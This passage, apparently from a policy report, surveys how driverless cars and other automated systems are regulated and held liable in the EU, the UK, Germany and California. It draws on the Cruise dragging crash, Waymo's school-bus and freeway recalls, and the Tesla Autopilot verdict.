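In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before manufacturers can sell it. EU rules have allowed the approval of driverless vehicles since 2022, but limit each type to 1,500 registrations a year. The European Commission had planned to have rules for unlimited numbers by July 2024. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the limit only in March 2026, and only for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. These parking systems must pass a test in which a person overrides or switches off the moving car from outside.

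Robotaxis are still rare in Europe. Uber launched a commercial service in Zagreb in April 2026 with the Chinese company Pony.ai, and 17 countries have signed a declaration on coordinated cross-border testing, according to China Daily's *Europe gives green light to driverless cars* (2026). Type approval covers the vehicle, while national laws, such as Germany's, determine where it may operate and who supervises it.

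On 24 June 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules voted for the first international regulation of driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). At the time, it was expected to come into force in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The version that European authorities would use, draft Regulation 185, will take longer. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July and gave them six months to object. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's members object, so it can't come into force before the end of January 2027.

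UN Regulation 157, for Level 3 cars, sets precise limits, such as the ten seconds a driver has to take over. The new regulation relies less on pass-or-fail tests and more on an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting once the cars are on the road, according to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Each car must also record safety data, and manufacturers must show that it drives at least as safely as a competent human. This approach suits a system that may face almost any situation on a street, because no list of tests could cover them all. But it requires the authority to have people who can find the weak points in a company's argument, and the company to report honestly.

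The meeting records also show that Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities applied to countries that accept another country's approval, as well as to the country that granted it. The British representative replied that it applied only to the approving authority. An authority in a receiving country might therefore have to raise concerns about a car on its own streets with the foreign authority that approved it, although the receiving country's traffic law would still apply.

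Work on amendments has already begun. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs (2026). San Francisco's power cut was a failure of this kind. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), a statement from the international motoring federation, welcomes the regulations but describes them as the start of a framework, not definitive validation of the technology.

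### The AI Act's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act closely resembles the middle cell of the oversight grid. It requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

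Article 14 doesn't apply directly to robotaxis, because Article 2 of the Act exempts products covered by the EU's existing vehicle and aviation laws, including drones, from nearly all of its requirements. The Commission only has to take those requirements into account when it writes new technical rules under the older laws. Article 14 will therefore affect driverless cars only if the Commission includes a similar requirement in the type-approval rules. The Act does apply directly to AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic, such as a system that controls a city's traffic lights.

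The exemption is reasonable because it spares manufacturers from needing two overlapping approvals. Article 14 would also be hard to apply to cars without deciding what effective oversight means when one person assists 40 of them. If the Commission required a dedicated supervisor with a stop button for each car, it would bring back the safety driver and the inattention that contributed to the Tempe crash.

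### What Cruise didn't tell the regulators

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Chevrolet Bolt belonging to Cruise, the robotaxi company of General Motors (GM), was waiting beside a human-driven Nissan at a red light in central San Francisco. When the light turned green, both cars crossed the junction. A woman was crossing the far side against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Bolt, which began to brake but struck her at about 19 mph (30 km/h). The Nissan's driver fled.

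The Bolt stopped with the woman underneath it. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay in place after some collisions and to clear the lane after others. The software wrongly identified the impact as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over. It dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching nearly 8 mph (12 km/h), before it stopped again. According to the engineering firm Exponent, which analysed the crash for Cruise, a side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout. The software detected them briefly but never classified or tracked them. The woman survived with serious injuries.

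A human driver caused the first impact. Cruise's fallback manoeuvre, meant to move the car somewhere safer, caused the dragging, which was over before a remote assistant could have helped. A review before approval might have caught the fault if someone had asked what the car does when a person is underneath it.

Cruise's staff knew about the dragging by the next morning. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate its conduct, found that more than 100 employees knew before or during that day's meetings with officials. Staff planned to show a video of the whole event rather than describe it. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The DMV stated that its officials had seen only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this. The department then heard about the second movement from another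 agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service. It judged the cars unsafe and found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay penalties of $112,500 to the Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report. That December GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, in which it had invested more than $10 billion.

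Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards regulators, but didn't find that Cruise had set out to deceive regulators. The DMV had the power to take the cars off the road from the first day but didn't use it for three weeks, because Cruise held the video and the department didn't know what to ask for. The fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of GM's size, and losing the permits was a far heavier penalty.

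### Crashes that companies must report

NHTSA could punish Cruise for its reports under the Standing General Order, which the agency issued in June 2021. The order requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report a serious crash, such as one that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or set off an air bag. An amendment in June 2025 extended the deadline to five days. Companies report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

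Before the order, NHTSA learned of many such crashes from the news. Outsiders can now use the public list of reports for studies, although companies can ask NHTSA to keep parts of their accounts confidential. Companies still write their own descriptions of crashes and can leave out a great deal, as Cruise did. Police reports or hospital records may help check these descriptions, but they do not contain the car's video.

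The order also covers only crashes, so it does not apply when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance or passes a stopped school bus without touching anyone. California's 2026 rules go further and require data on system failures, hard braking and cars that become stuck, as well as collisions and miles driven. The DMV could at least use the figures on stuck cars and mileage to compare companies on one of the measures they withheld from Senator Markey.

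### California's new powers

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn. They couldn't write a ticket, because tickets went to drivers. Since 1 July 2026, officers have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company instead, and the company must respond within 72 hours. According to Covington, the DMV can also demand information about traffic violations or risky behaviour. The notice is not a fine, and it seems to matter mainly because a series of notices would give the DMV a reason to restrict the company's permit.

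Other new rules apply while the cars are driving. Each car needs a two-way voice link, and the company must answer calls from police, firefighters and other emergency staff within 30 seconds. Waymo's hotline had fallen far short of this during the San Francisco power cut. The rule in effect requires companies to keep some reserve staff for times when many calls arrive at once.

Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars by sending the companies an electronic boundary. If a gas main breaks in a city centre, for example, the fire department can send each company the boundary of the surrounding blocks. The company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave and avoid the area, and no more cars may enter until the incident is over. At 25 mph (40 km/h) a car travels about 1.3 km in two minutes, so on clear streets most cars could be out soon after they receive the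 instruction. A company whose cars break the restriction risks limits on its permit or a suspension.

This order would have helped less during the power cut, because cars stuck at one dark traffic light would have met more dark lights on the way out. It might still have kept other cars from entering the area. An official also has to know there is a problem before drawing a boundary, and the rule doesn't let anyone outside the company see where the cars are.

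The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote assistants and require permits for remote drivers. No American state had previously regulated these workers in such detail, and companies had largely decided for themselves what qualifications to require.

Finally, the DMV can limit a company's fleet size, its vehicles' speed, and where and in what weather they drive. In August 2023, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a collision with a fire engine. Cruise agreed, but a company might refuse a request. A targeted limit also lets the department address a specific fault when a full suspension would seem excessive. Covington reports that the Teamsters union vowed to challenge the rules in court and that leading state and federal politicians promised to overturn them.

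### A school bus recall that may not have worked

Waymo's trouble with school buses tested the federal recall system. In autumn 2025 a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation in October. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that school officials counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. The Austin district had cameras on its buses, so it could see what had happened without asking Waymo.

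Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the software on all affected cars by 17 November 2025, and it filed the formal recall on 10 December. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends wirelessly. NHTSA doesn't have to approve the remedy first, so it relies on later incidents to judge whether the update worked.

On 6 November 2026, almost a year after the update, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the remedy was adequate. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the defect could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it, and that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the public version of the filing does not give the total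 number of incidents. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that Waymo's recall filing mentioned no collisions.

The update may have reduced the rate of violations even though most of them came after it. For example, if cars broke the law 10 times in the three months before the update and 15 times in the year after, the monthly rate fell by more than half. The number of cars also grew, and people probably reported more cases once the problem was in the news. Still, the figures show that the update didn't solve the problem. At least one later case, in Austin in January, followed a remote assistant's wrong answer, so a better bus detector alone might not have prevented it.

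Waymo replied that its cars had received no school bus citations since March. That is encouraging, but a car is cited only if an officer or a camera catches it, and schools were on summer holiday for some of those months. A regulator with the fleet's own records could search for every encounter with a school bus and calculate the rate of violations. NHTSA can use the query to request those records.

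### Construction zones and the freeway ban

California's DMV acted much faster after Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closed parts of freeways. On 18 May 2026, several drove into active construction zones in the state. Waymo suspended its freeway trips, and in June it filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such cases. Its cars began returning to freeways at the end of July, according to Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

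On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 in San Francisco during a traffic break, in which police cars weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. A widely shared video shows an officer swerving in front of the Waymo car to make it slow down. Potter describes both incidents in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The article also quotes Waymo, which said that the Route 101 case involved no injuries or collisions and called the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

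The DMV disagreed, and on 11 November it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways under both the commercial and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active construction zones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the November cases followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures.

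The ban became public on 17 November. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in all five areas where it had offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, which are outside the DMV's authority, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The company continued to serve ordinary streets and to test its cars on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The DMV hasn't set a date for lifting the ban, and first wants Waymo to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

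The DMV imposed the ban six days after the incident near Burlingame, without waiting for a crash. NHTSA's query about the school bus update came almost a year after Waymo had finished it. The DMV acted faster partly because it can restrict a permit, while NHTSA has to build a case that a defect exists. Evidence of the Burlingame incident was also easier to obtain than evidence in the Cruise case, because construction crews and police officers had been at the scene and a video of the traffic break was already circulating.

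In both of Waymo's recalls, however, the failures continued after the company updated its software. The DMV let Waymo's cars return to freeways in July, and the fault reappeared about three months later, in traffic and near workers. A test on closed roads with unfamiliar layouts of cones and barriers might have revealed the fault sooner. The DMV's demand for proof could lead to such a test, depending on what evidence the agency accepts.

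### Judging the cars by their results

Waymo and its supporters can point to its crash record in response. If driverless cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do, requiring closer human control could lead to more deaths by slowing their spread. It could also make the cars worse, as the mistaken answer in Austin suggests. On this view, an authority should set a safety standard, measure the results and leave the method to the company.

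Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter. A 2025 study by Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* shows how the company makes such comparisons. They counted the crashes that Waymo had reported to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, over 56.7 million miles without a safety driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. They then compared the rate per mile with that of human drivers in the same places, which they calculated from police records and estimates of mileage.

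To make the comparison fair, the researchers added an estimate to the human figures for the many minor crashes that police records miss. They also gave more weight to busy districts, where Waymo's cars spend much of their time and people crash more often. They found that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo instead used liability claims, which reflect who was responsible. It found 88 percent fewer claims for property damage and 92 percent fewer for injuries over 25.3 million miles.

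Waymo's employees wrote or helped write both studies, but the crash reports are public, so others can check much of the work. A stronger objection is that the human benchmark includes drivers who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. The UN regulation compares the car with a competent human driver, which is a higher standard but much harder to measure.

Deaths are too rare for the early figures to say much. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it is safer than American drivers. They used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, its chance of driving *N* miles without a death would be e^(−rate × *N*). This falls to 5 percent when the rate times *N* is about 3:

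miles needed = 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million

If one death occurred, the fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles. These figures also assume that the software stays the same, but companies update it often. An update that makes the cars better overall could still introduce a new fault, which might not show up in the average for many miles.

Averages also don't show where the risk lies. The study of 56.7 million miles covered only ordinary streets, so it can't show how the cars behave in a closed freeway lane. Even if an average included freeways, a few incidents near construction crews might hardly change it, despite the considerable danger to those crews. Tsipursky (2026) similarly argues in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* that a car that is safer than a person on an average road may still do badly when conditions become unruly. Crash statistics might also leave out a blocked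 ambulance, even if the patient dies.

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on city streets, and a regulator would be wrong to ignore it. But Waymo's record isn't evidence that other companies' cars are safe, and a regulator that relies on results depends even more on complete and honest reports. The DMV did not need to dispute Waymo's average safety record to ban its cars from freeways, because it had identified a specific failure that recurred after an attempted repair.

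### The grid for driverless cars

With these instruments in place, the oversight grid for a robotaxi service in California in late 2026 looks like this:

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Permits based on test miles and a safety case | Emergency officials can order cars out of an area; no outside body watches the trips | Crash reports, recalls, notices of noncompliance, permit limits and penalties |
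| Socio-technical | Training and qualification of remote staff; choice of streets | Remote assistance when the car asks for it; voice link for emergency staff | Company reviews its assistants' answers and retrains those who make mistakes |
| Technical | Limits on where and when the car may drive | Software checks the advice it receives; minimal risk condition | Video and logs, which the company holds |

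Operator control during use is only partly in place, because it covers only cars that signal for help. The three cars that entered the closure near Burlingame may never have done so. Cruise's car began to pull over within seconds of the impact, and few supervisors could have noticed the woman and stopped the car in that time, even if they were watching only one car.

The DMV provides reasonably good live institutional oversight of the service as a whole, because it can restrict a running fleet within days. During a single trip, only the emergency officials can act in time. They are independent of the company and have real power, but they see the fire or flood, not the cars. The gap that Verdiesen found for weapons therefore also exists during individual robotaxi trips.

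Other countries have tried to fill this gap. China's national rules for road tests, from 2021, require test cars to transmit their position and control mode in real time, and cities such as Beijing run platforms that collect this kind of data. The Chinese transport ministry's safety guidelines of December 2023 also require at least one remote safety operator for every three driverless taxis, compared with about one assistant for every 43 Waymo cars. An official with a live map of the fleet could see dozens of cars stall at once and call the company before traffic backed up. To notice that a car was about to pass a school bus, the official would also need video and someone to watch it. Live data would also let authorities follow passengers' movements. This is a serious drawback, but a regulator could reduce it by collecting only the positions of cars that have stopped in traffic.

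## Who answers when a car drives itself

Penalties and permit limits can make future crashes less likely, but they don't help people who have already been injured. Somebody has to pay for their treatment, and they may also want to know what went wrong and who was at fault. When a human is driving, these questions start with the driver. Since 2017, lawmakers in Germany, Britain and the European Union have been working out who should answer for a crash when the car drives itself. According to an influential argument from 2004, there may be nobody who can fairly take the driver's share of the blame.

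### The responsibility gap

The argument comes from Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He wrote about learning machines in general, such as lifts that adapt to the movements of people in an office tower. He reasons roughly as follows:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, either the operator or the manufacturer meets this condition. The manual tells operators what the machine will do, so they accept responsibility when they switch it on. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is to blame for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
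3. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it learns after it leaves the factory. A neural network stores this as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, and a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. The manufacturer therefore can't predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator can't solve this by watching. The machine may be too fast or have more information than the operator, and a human expert for every machine would defeat its purpose.
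5. Neither of them had enough control or foresight, so it would be unjust to blame either.

In one of Matthias's examples, a robot pet learns to save its battery by galloping and then injures a small child. The manufacturer didn't program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up learning machines, so he concludes that morality and law have to deal with this gap in responsibility.

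The third step fits driverless cars less well than robot pets. Robotaxi companies generally train their software centrally, test a version and send it to the whole fleet, so a car doesn't learn on its own between updates. The networks are still hard to interpret, but the company can measure how often they fail. Matthias thinks such statistics don't help, because a figure for lifts in general can't guarantee how a particular lift will behave.

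It seems too strict to hold a company responsible only if it could foresee the exact accident. A company that knows its cars misjudge one school bus in a thousand can't predict which bus will be next, but it can keep the cars away from schools until the rate falls. People are often blamed for taking a known risk, such as driving with worn brakes, even if they couldn't foresee the particular accident that followed.

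### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers reply that Matthias combined several problems. They distinguish four gaps:

- **Culpability:** nobody can fairly take the blame.
- **Moral accountability:** nobody can explain the machine's behaviour to the people it affected.
- **Public accountability:** officials or companies don't answer to a public forum.
- **Active responsibility:** the people who build or run the machine don't recognise that preventing harm is their job.

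Matthias was mainly concerned with culpability. A crash can involve one of these gaps without the others. In the Austin school bus case, much of the explanation was in the records, whether or not anyone deserved blame. In the Cruise case, regulators didn't get a full account at first.

Another reply is that many harmful actions come from design choices, which investigators can trace to people. Uber's braking delay and Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre are examples. No machine had learned either by itself, and people could have foreseen the danger.

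Responsibility is hard to trace when dozens of people contributed to a design, which is Bovens's problem of many hands. A careful company may also test its cars well and still miss a fault that nobody could have expected, in which case nobody is to blame. But that also happens without learning machines. In Matthias's own example, a technician loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is at fault, and society bears the cost.

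The law can also make someone pay without blaming anyone. Since 1909, German law has held a car's keeper (the person or company that runs it and bears its costs) liable for injuries the car causes, without proof of fault. Matthias mentions insurance in a footnote as a way to spread the cost of blameless accidents. Liability without fault and insurance largely solve the compensation problem, but a bereaved family may still want an explanation or a punishment, which an insurer's payment doesn't provide.

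### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2017 to let drivers turn their attention away from the road while an automated system drives. Drivers must stay alert enough to take over when the system signals them to or when they obviously need to. The car has to record whether the person or the system was driving.

A further amendment, in force since July 2021, allows driverless cars in approved areas. It requires a technical supervisor, who must be an individual, not a company. The supervisor can switch off the driving function remotely and approve manoeuvres the car proposes. If the car stops in a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers and take steps to keep traffic safe.

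The supervisor doesn't have to watch each car continuously, and the Act sets no maximum number of cars per supervisor. Most of the duties begin when the car sends a signal. German supervisors therefore depend on the software to detect when it can't handle a situation, much as Waymo's remote assistants do.

The victim doesn't have to prove that the supervisor did anything wrong, because the keeper is liable without fault. This liability is capped at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the ordinary limit, and the keeper must have insurance that also covers the supervisor. The keeper also has to store data such as the car's position and the times when someone approved a manoeuvre. People with claims from a crash can request the data they need.

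A named supervisor gives investigators someone to question, but that person could also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a crash they had little control over. Before blaming a supervisor, a court would need to know what the car had shown the supervisor and how many other cars needed help at the time.

### Britain's responsible companies

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* relies more on companies. Every car that the government authorises to drive itself must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the car drives itself safely and legally. The entity must be of good repute and in good financial standing.

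If nobody in the car is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey. The operator has general responsibility for detecting problems as well as responding to them. A company whose staff see a car only when it sends a request for help might not meet this standard, depending on regulations the government still has to write.

A "user-in-charge" is a person who could take control while the car is driving itself. Suppose a user-in-charge is reading in the driver's seat when her authorised car runs a red light. She has committed no offence, because the Act gives her immunity for the way the car drives. If the car asks her to take over and she is still reading when the time allowed runs out, she loses the immunity. But the car is supposed to deal safely with her lack of response, and she keeps the immunity for an offence that results from its failure to do so.

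The immunity doesn't cover the user-in-charge's own condition, so she can still commit an offence by being drunk. It also excludes unpaid tolls, and illegal parking if she chooses to leave the car. To rely on it in court, she has to prove that she was the user-in-charge and, in most cases, that the time for taking over had not run out, and she will probably need the car's data to do so.

The authorised entity doesn't automatically take on her criminal liability. The government can fine the entity and can suspend its authorisation, even on suspicion while an investigation continues. The Act's heaviest penalties for companies concern safety information. Providing false information, or withholding what the government requires, carries up to five years in prison. The maximum is 14 years if accurate information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and an incident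 of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone.

Senior managers who consent to or connive in a false report also commit the basic offence. So does the person the company nominated as responsible for the information, unless they can prove they took all reasonable precautions. Under such a law, Cruise's incomplete reports might have led to charges against individuals. These offences avoid much of Matthias's problem, because a manager can control what the company tells the government even if nobody can predict exactly what the car will do.

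The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find their causes, without deciding who was to blame. They can demand data, search premises and interview a witness before the police do. Their reports may include facts from which readers can infer blame, but may not give an opinion about it. The transport secretary appoints the inspectors, who are civil servants, and also authorises the cars. The inspectors are therefore independent of the companies, but less clearly independent of the government's decision to allow the cars on the road.

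### What applies in Britain in late 2026

Most of this system isn't in force yet. The permit scheme for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but without its civil penalties, according to *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* records that the offence of tampering with a vehicle has also covered self-driving equipment and software since 1 January. From 7 January 2027, businesses may not market a car to British users as "self-driving" or "driverless" unless the government has approved it as self-driving.

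The government can't authorise any cars under the Act until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles. A consultation on the draft ended on 9 September 2026. The *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* is working towards full implementation in 2027. Until then, nobody has the Act's new immunity, and none of its authorised entities or no-blame inspectors are in place.

Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars have ordinary private hire licences, so a licensed driver must sit ready to intervene and remains legally responsible even while the software drives. The driver's position is close to Vasquez's in Tempe, but with passengers on board.

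The government needs Transport for London's consent to issue a permit to operate without a driver in London. London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) urges Transport for London to require clear plans for data sharing and for dealing with the emergency services. The Assembly's committee wasn't convinced that safety results from American cities would hold on London's streets. At the time, no company had finished even the first stage of the permit process.

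The law on compensation is further along. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) notes that the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 is already in force. If a car on the government's list of self-driving vehicles causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to show that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

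### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers older products, so for years some cars on the road will fall under the old rules and others under the new. Member states must write the new directive into national law.

Under both directives, the manufacturer is liable if a defective product causes harm, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or, under the new directive, the safety that the law requires. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, so the developer of a car's driving software can be liable as well as the carmaker. Lawyers had disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the old directive.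 Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by software updates they control.

Under the directive, courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale, and a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. A small responsibility gap remains because some countries let a manufacturer escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect.

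### An injured cyclist and the maker's logs

Suppose a driverless car that went on sale in the EU in 2027 turns right and hits a cyclist in the lane beside it. The cyclist has €80,000 in medical costs and lost earnings, and she remembers little of the crash. The manufacturer says she swerved, and it holds the video and the logs.

She first has to make her claim plausible, perhaps with a witness statement and photographs of the damage. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. This would probably include the last minute of video and the software's record of what it detected, but not all of the source code. If the maker objects that the logs contain trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees them. It can also require the maker to present the data in an understandable form, because she could do little with raw sensor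 readings.

Her chances then depend on what the maker provides:

| What happens | Effect on her claim |
|---|---|
| The maker refuses to disclose the logs | The court presumes that the car was defective |
| The logs show that the car lost track of her for two seconds before it turned | She has strong evidence of a defect |
| The car detected her, but experts can't establish why it turned anyway | If proof is excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely, the court presumes one |
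| The video shows that she swerved into the car | Her claim probably fails |

She also has to connect the defect to her injury. The court presumes this connection if the injury is typical of the defect, as a cyclist's injury would be if the defect made the car lose track of cyclists. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions. If the court finds a defect but decides that she was partly at fault for riding without lights, it can reduce the award. A 25 percent reduction would leave her with €60,000.

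In Germany, a person injured by a self-driving car could claim from the car's keeper without proving a defect, and the keeper's insurer could then try to recover the money from the maker. Elsewhere, the injured person may depend more on a product liability claim against the maker.

The disclosure rule covers evidence that the maker has at its disposal. If the car never recorded the crash, or overwrote the recording before the injured person made her claim, the maker may have nothing to disclose. It isn't clear that the presumption that applies when a maker refuses disclosure would then help her. Rules that require cars to keep records, such as Germany's, therefore matter for compensation as well as for investigations.

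### The Benavides verdict against Tesla

An American case shows how a jury can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph (100 km/h) and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

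The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had allowed drivers to use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had done too little to keep them attentive. Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 percent of the fault to McGee and 33 percent to Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

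Tesla said it couldn't find important data from the crash, but an expert working for the plaintiffs later recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. The EU's disclosure rule might not have secured it quickly, since a court can't easily tell whether a company has lost evidence or is withholding it.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng, 2026). They argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation, and asked the court to cancel the award or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Under that limit, Tesla would owe about $172 million, made up of $43 million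 in compensation and $129 million in punitive damages. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems had stalled in committee in March.

Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so McGee was legally the driver and the jury could assign him 67 percent of the fault. If an empty robotaxi crashed, there would be no driver to blame, and a jury would have to divide the fault among the companies, their remote staff and any other people involved, or decide that nobody was at fault.

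### What each route gives a victim

The routes differ in what they give an injured person or a bereaved family:

| Route | Explanation | Compensation | Sanction | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution of a safety driver | Limited if the driver pleads guilty | Not the main purpose | Falls on one person | May deter carelessness but leaves the design unchanged |
| German keeper's liability | Little, though victims can request data | Up to €10 million per accident for deaths and injuries, without proof of fault or defect | None | Indirect, through the cost of insurance |
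| British offences over safety information | Some, if there is a trial | Not the main purpose | Up to 14 years in prison | Encourages honest reports |
| British no-blame investigation | Its main purpose | None | None | Identifies causes that others can fix |
| EU product claim | Logs, though perhaps not in public | Yes, if the product was defective | None beyond the payment | Gives makers a financial reason to fix defects |
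| American jury trial | Evidence in open court | Yes, but appeals can delay it for years | Punitive damages | Gives makers a strong financial reason to change |

Liability without fault is the best of these for someone who mainly needs money. It pays for an injury even when nobody can explain the software's decision, and the insurer and the maker can argue about the cause later. But an insurer may pay without anyone learning what went wrong. Settlements can have the same effect, because they usually end a case before a jury has decided what went wrong, though they can spare a family years of appeals. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports a settlement from September 2026.

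Explaining a crash can also conflict with punishing someone for it. Engineers may speak more openly to an inspector who isn't looking for someone to blame, which is why aviation keeps its accident investigations separate from the courts. But a victim may need the same facts to win a claim. The British Act leaves it to later regulations whether courts can use the inspectors' reports. If the regulations exclude them, an injured cyclist could read in a report why the car hit her and still have to prove it in court.

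## Firefighting drones that fly themselves, 2020 to 2026

Fire services already use drones that can fly a programmed route, hover and return home without anyone steering them. People still make most of the decisions about the fire, but the pilot's job is moving from flying one drone by hand towards supervising several that fly themselves, often out of the pilot's sight.

According to *Automatic Response* (Forrest, 2025), by August 2025 fire departments and the US Forest Service routinely used drones to look for hot spots, map burnt ground and light controlled burns. Some private firms also dropped small loads of water or retardant. Larger aircraft that could fight a fire without a pilot were still at the demonstration stage.

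### What a mistake costs

How closely a person needs to supervise a drone depends on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could correct it in time.

| Task | Possible cost of a mistake | What the drone does by itself | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scouting | A missed hot spot flares up | Flies a route and films it in infrared | What the images show and whether to send a crew |
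| Mapping | Crews rely on a fire edge that is wrong or out of date | Flies a grid over a set area | Which area to cover and whether to trust the map |
| Guiding people out | Someone walks into smoke or a dead end | So far, only appears to choose and address people, in trials with hidden operators | Where people should go |
| Lighting controlled burns | A fire starts on the wrong side of the line | Holds its course and releases the spheres | Where and when to burn |
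| Dropping water or retardant | The load hits people, or the aircraft hits a helicopter | In tests, follows computed routes to the water and the fire | Which fire to attack and with what |

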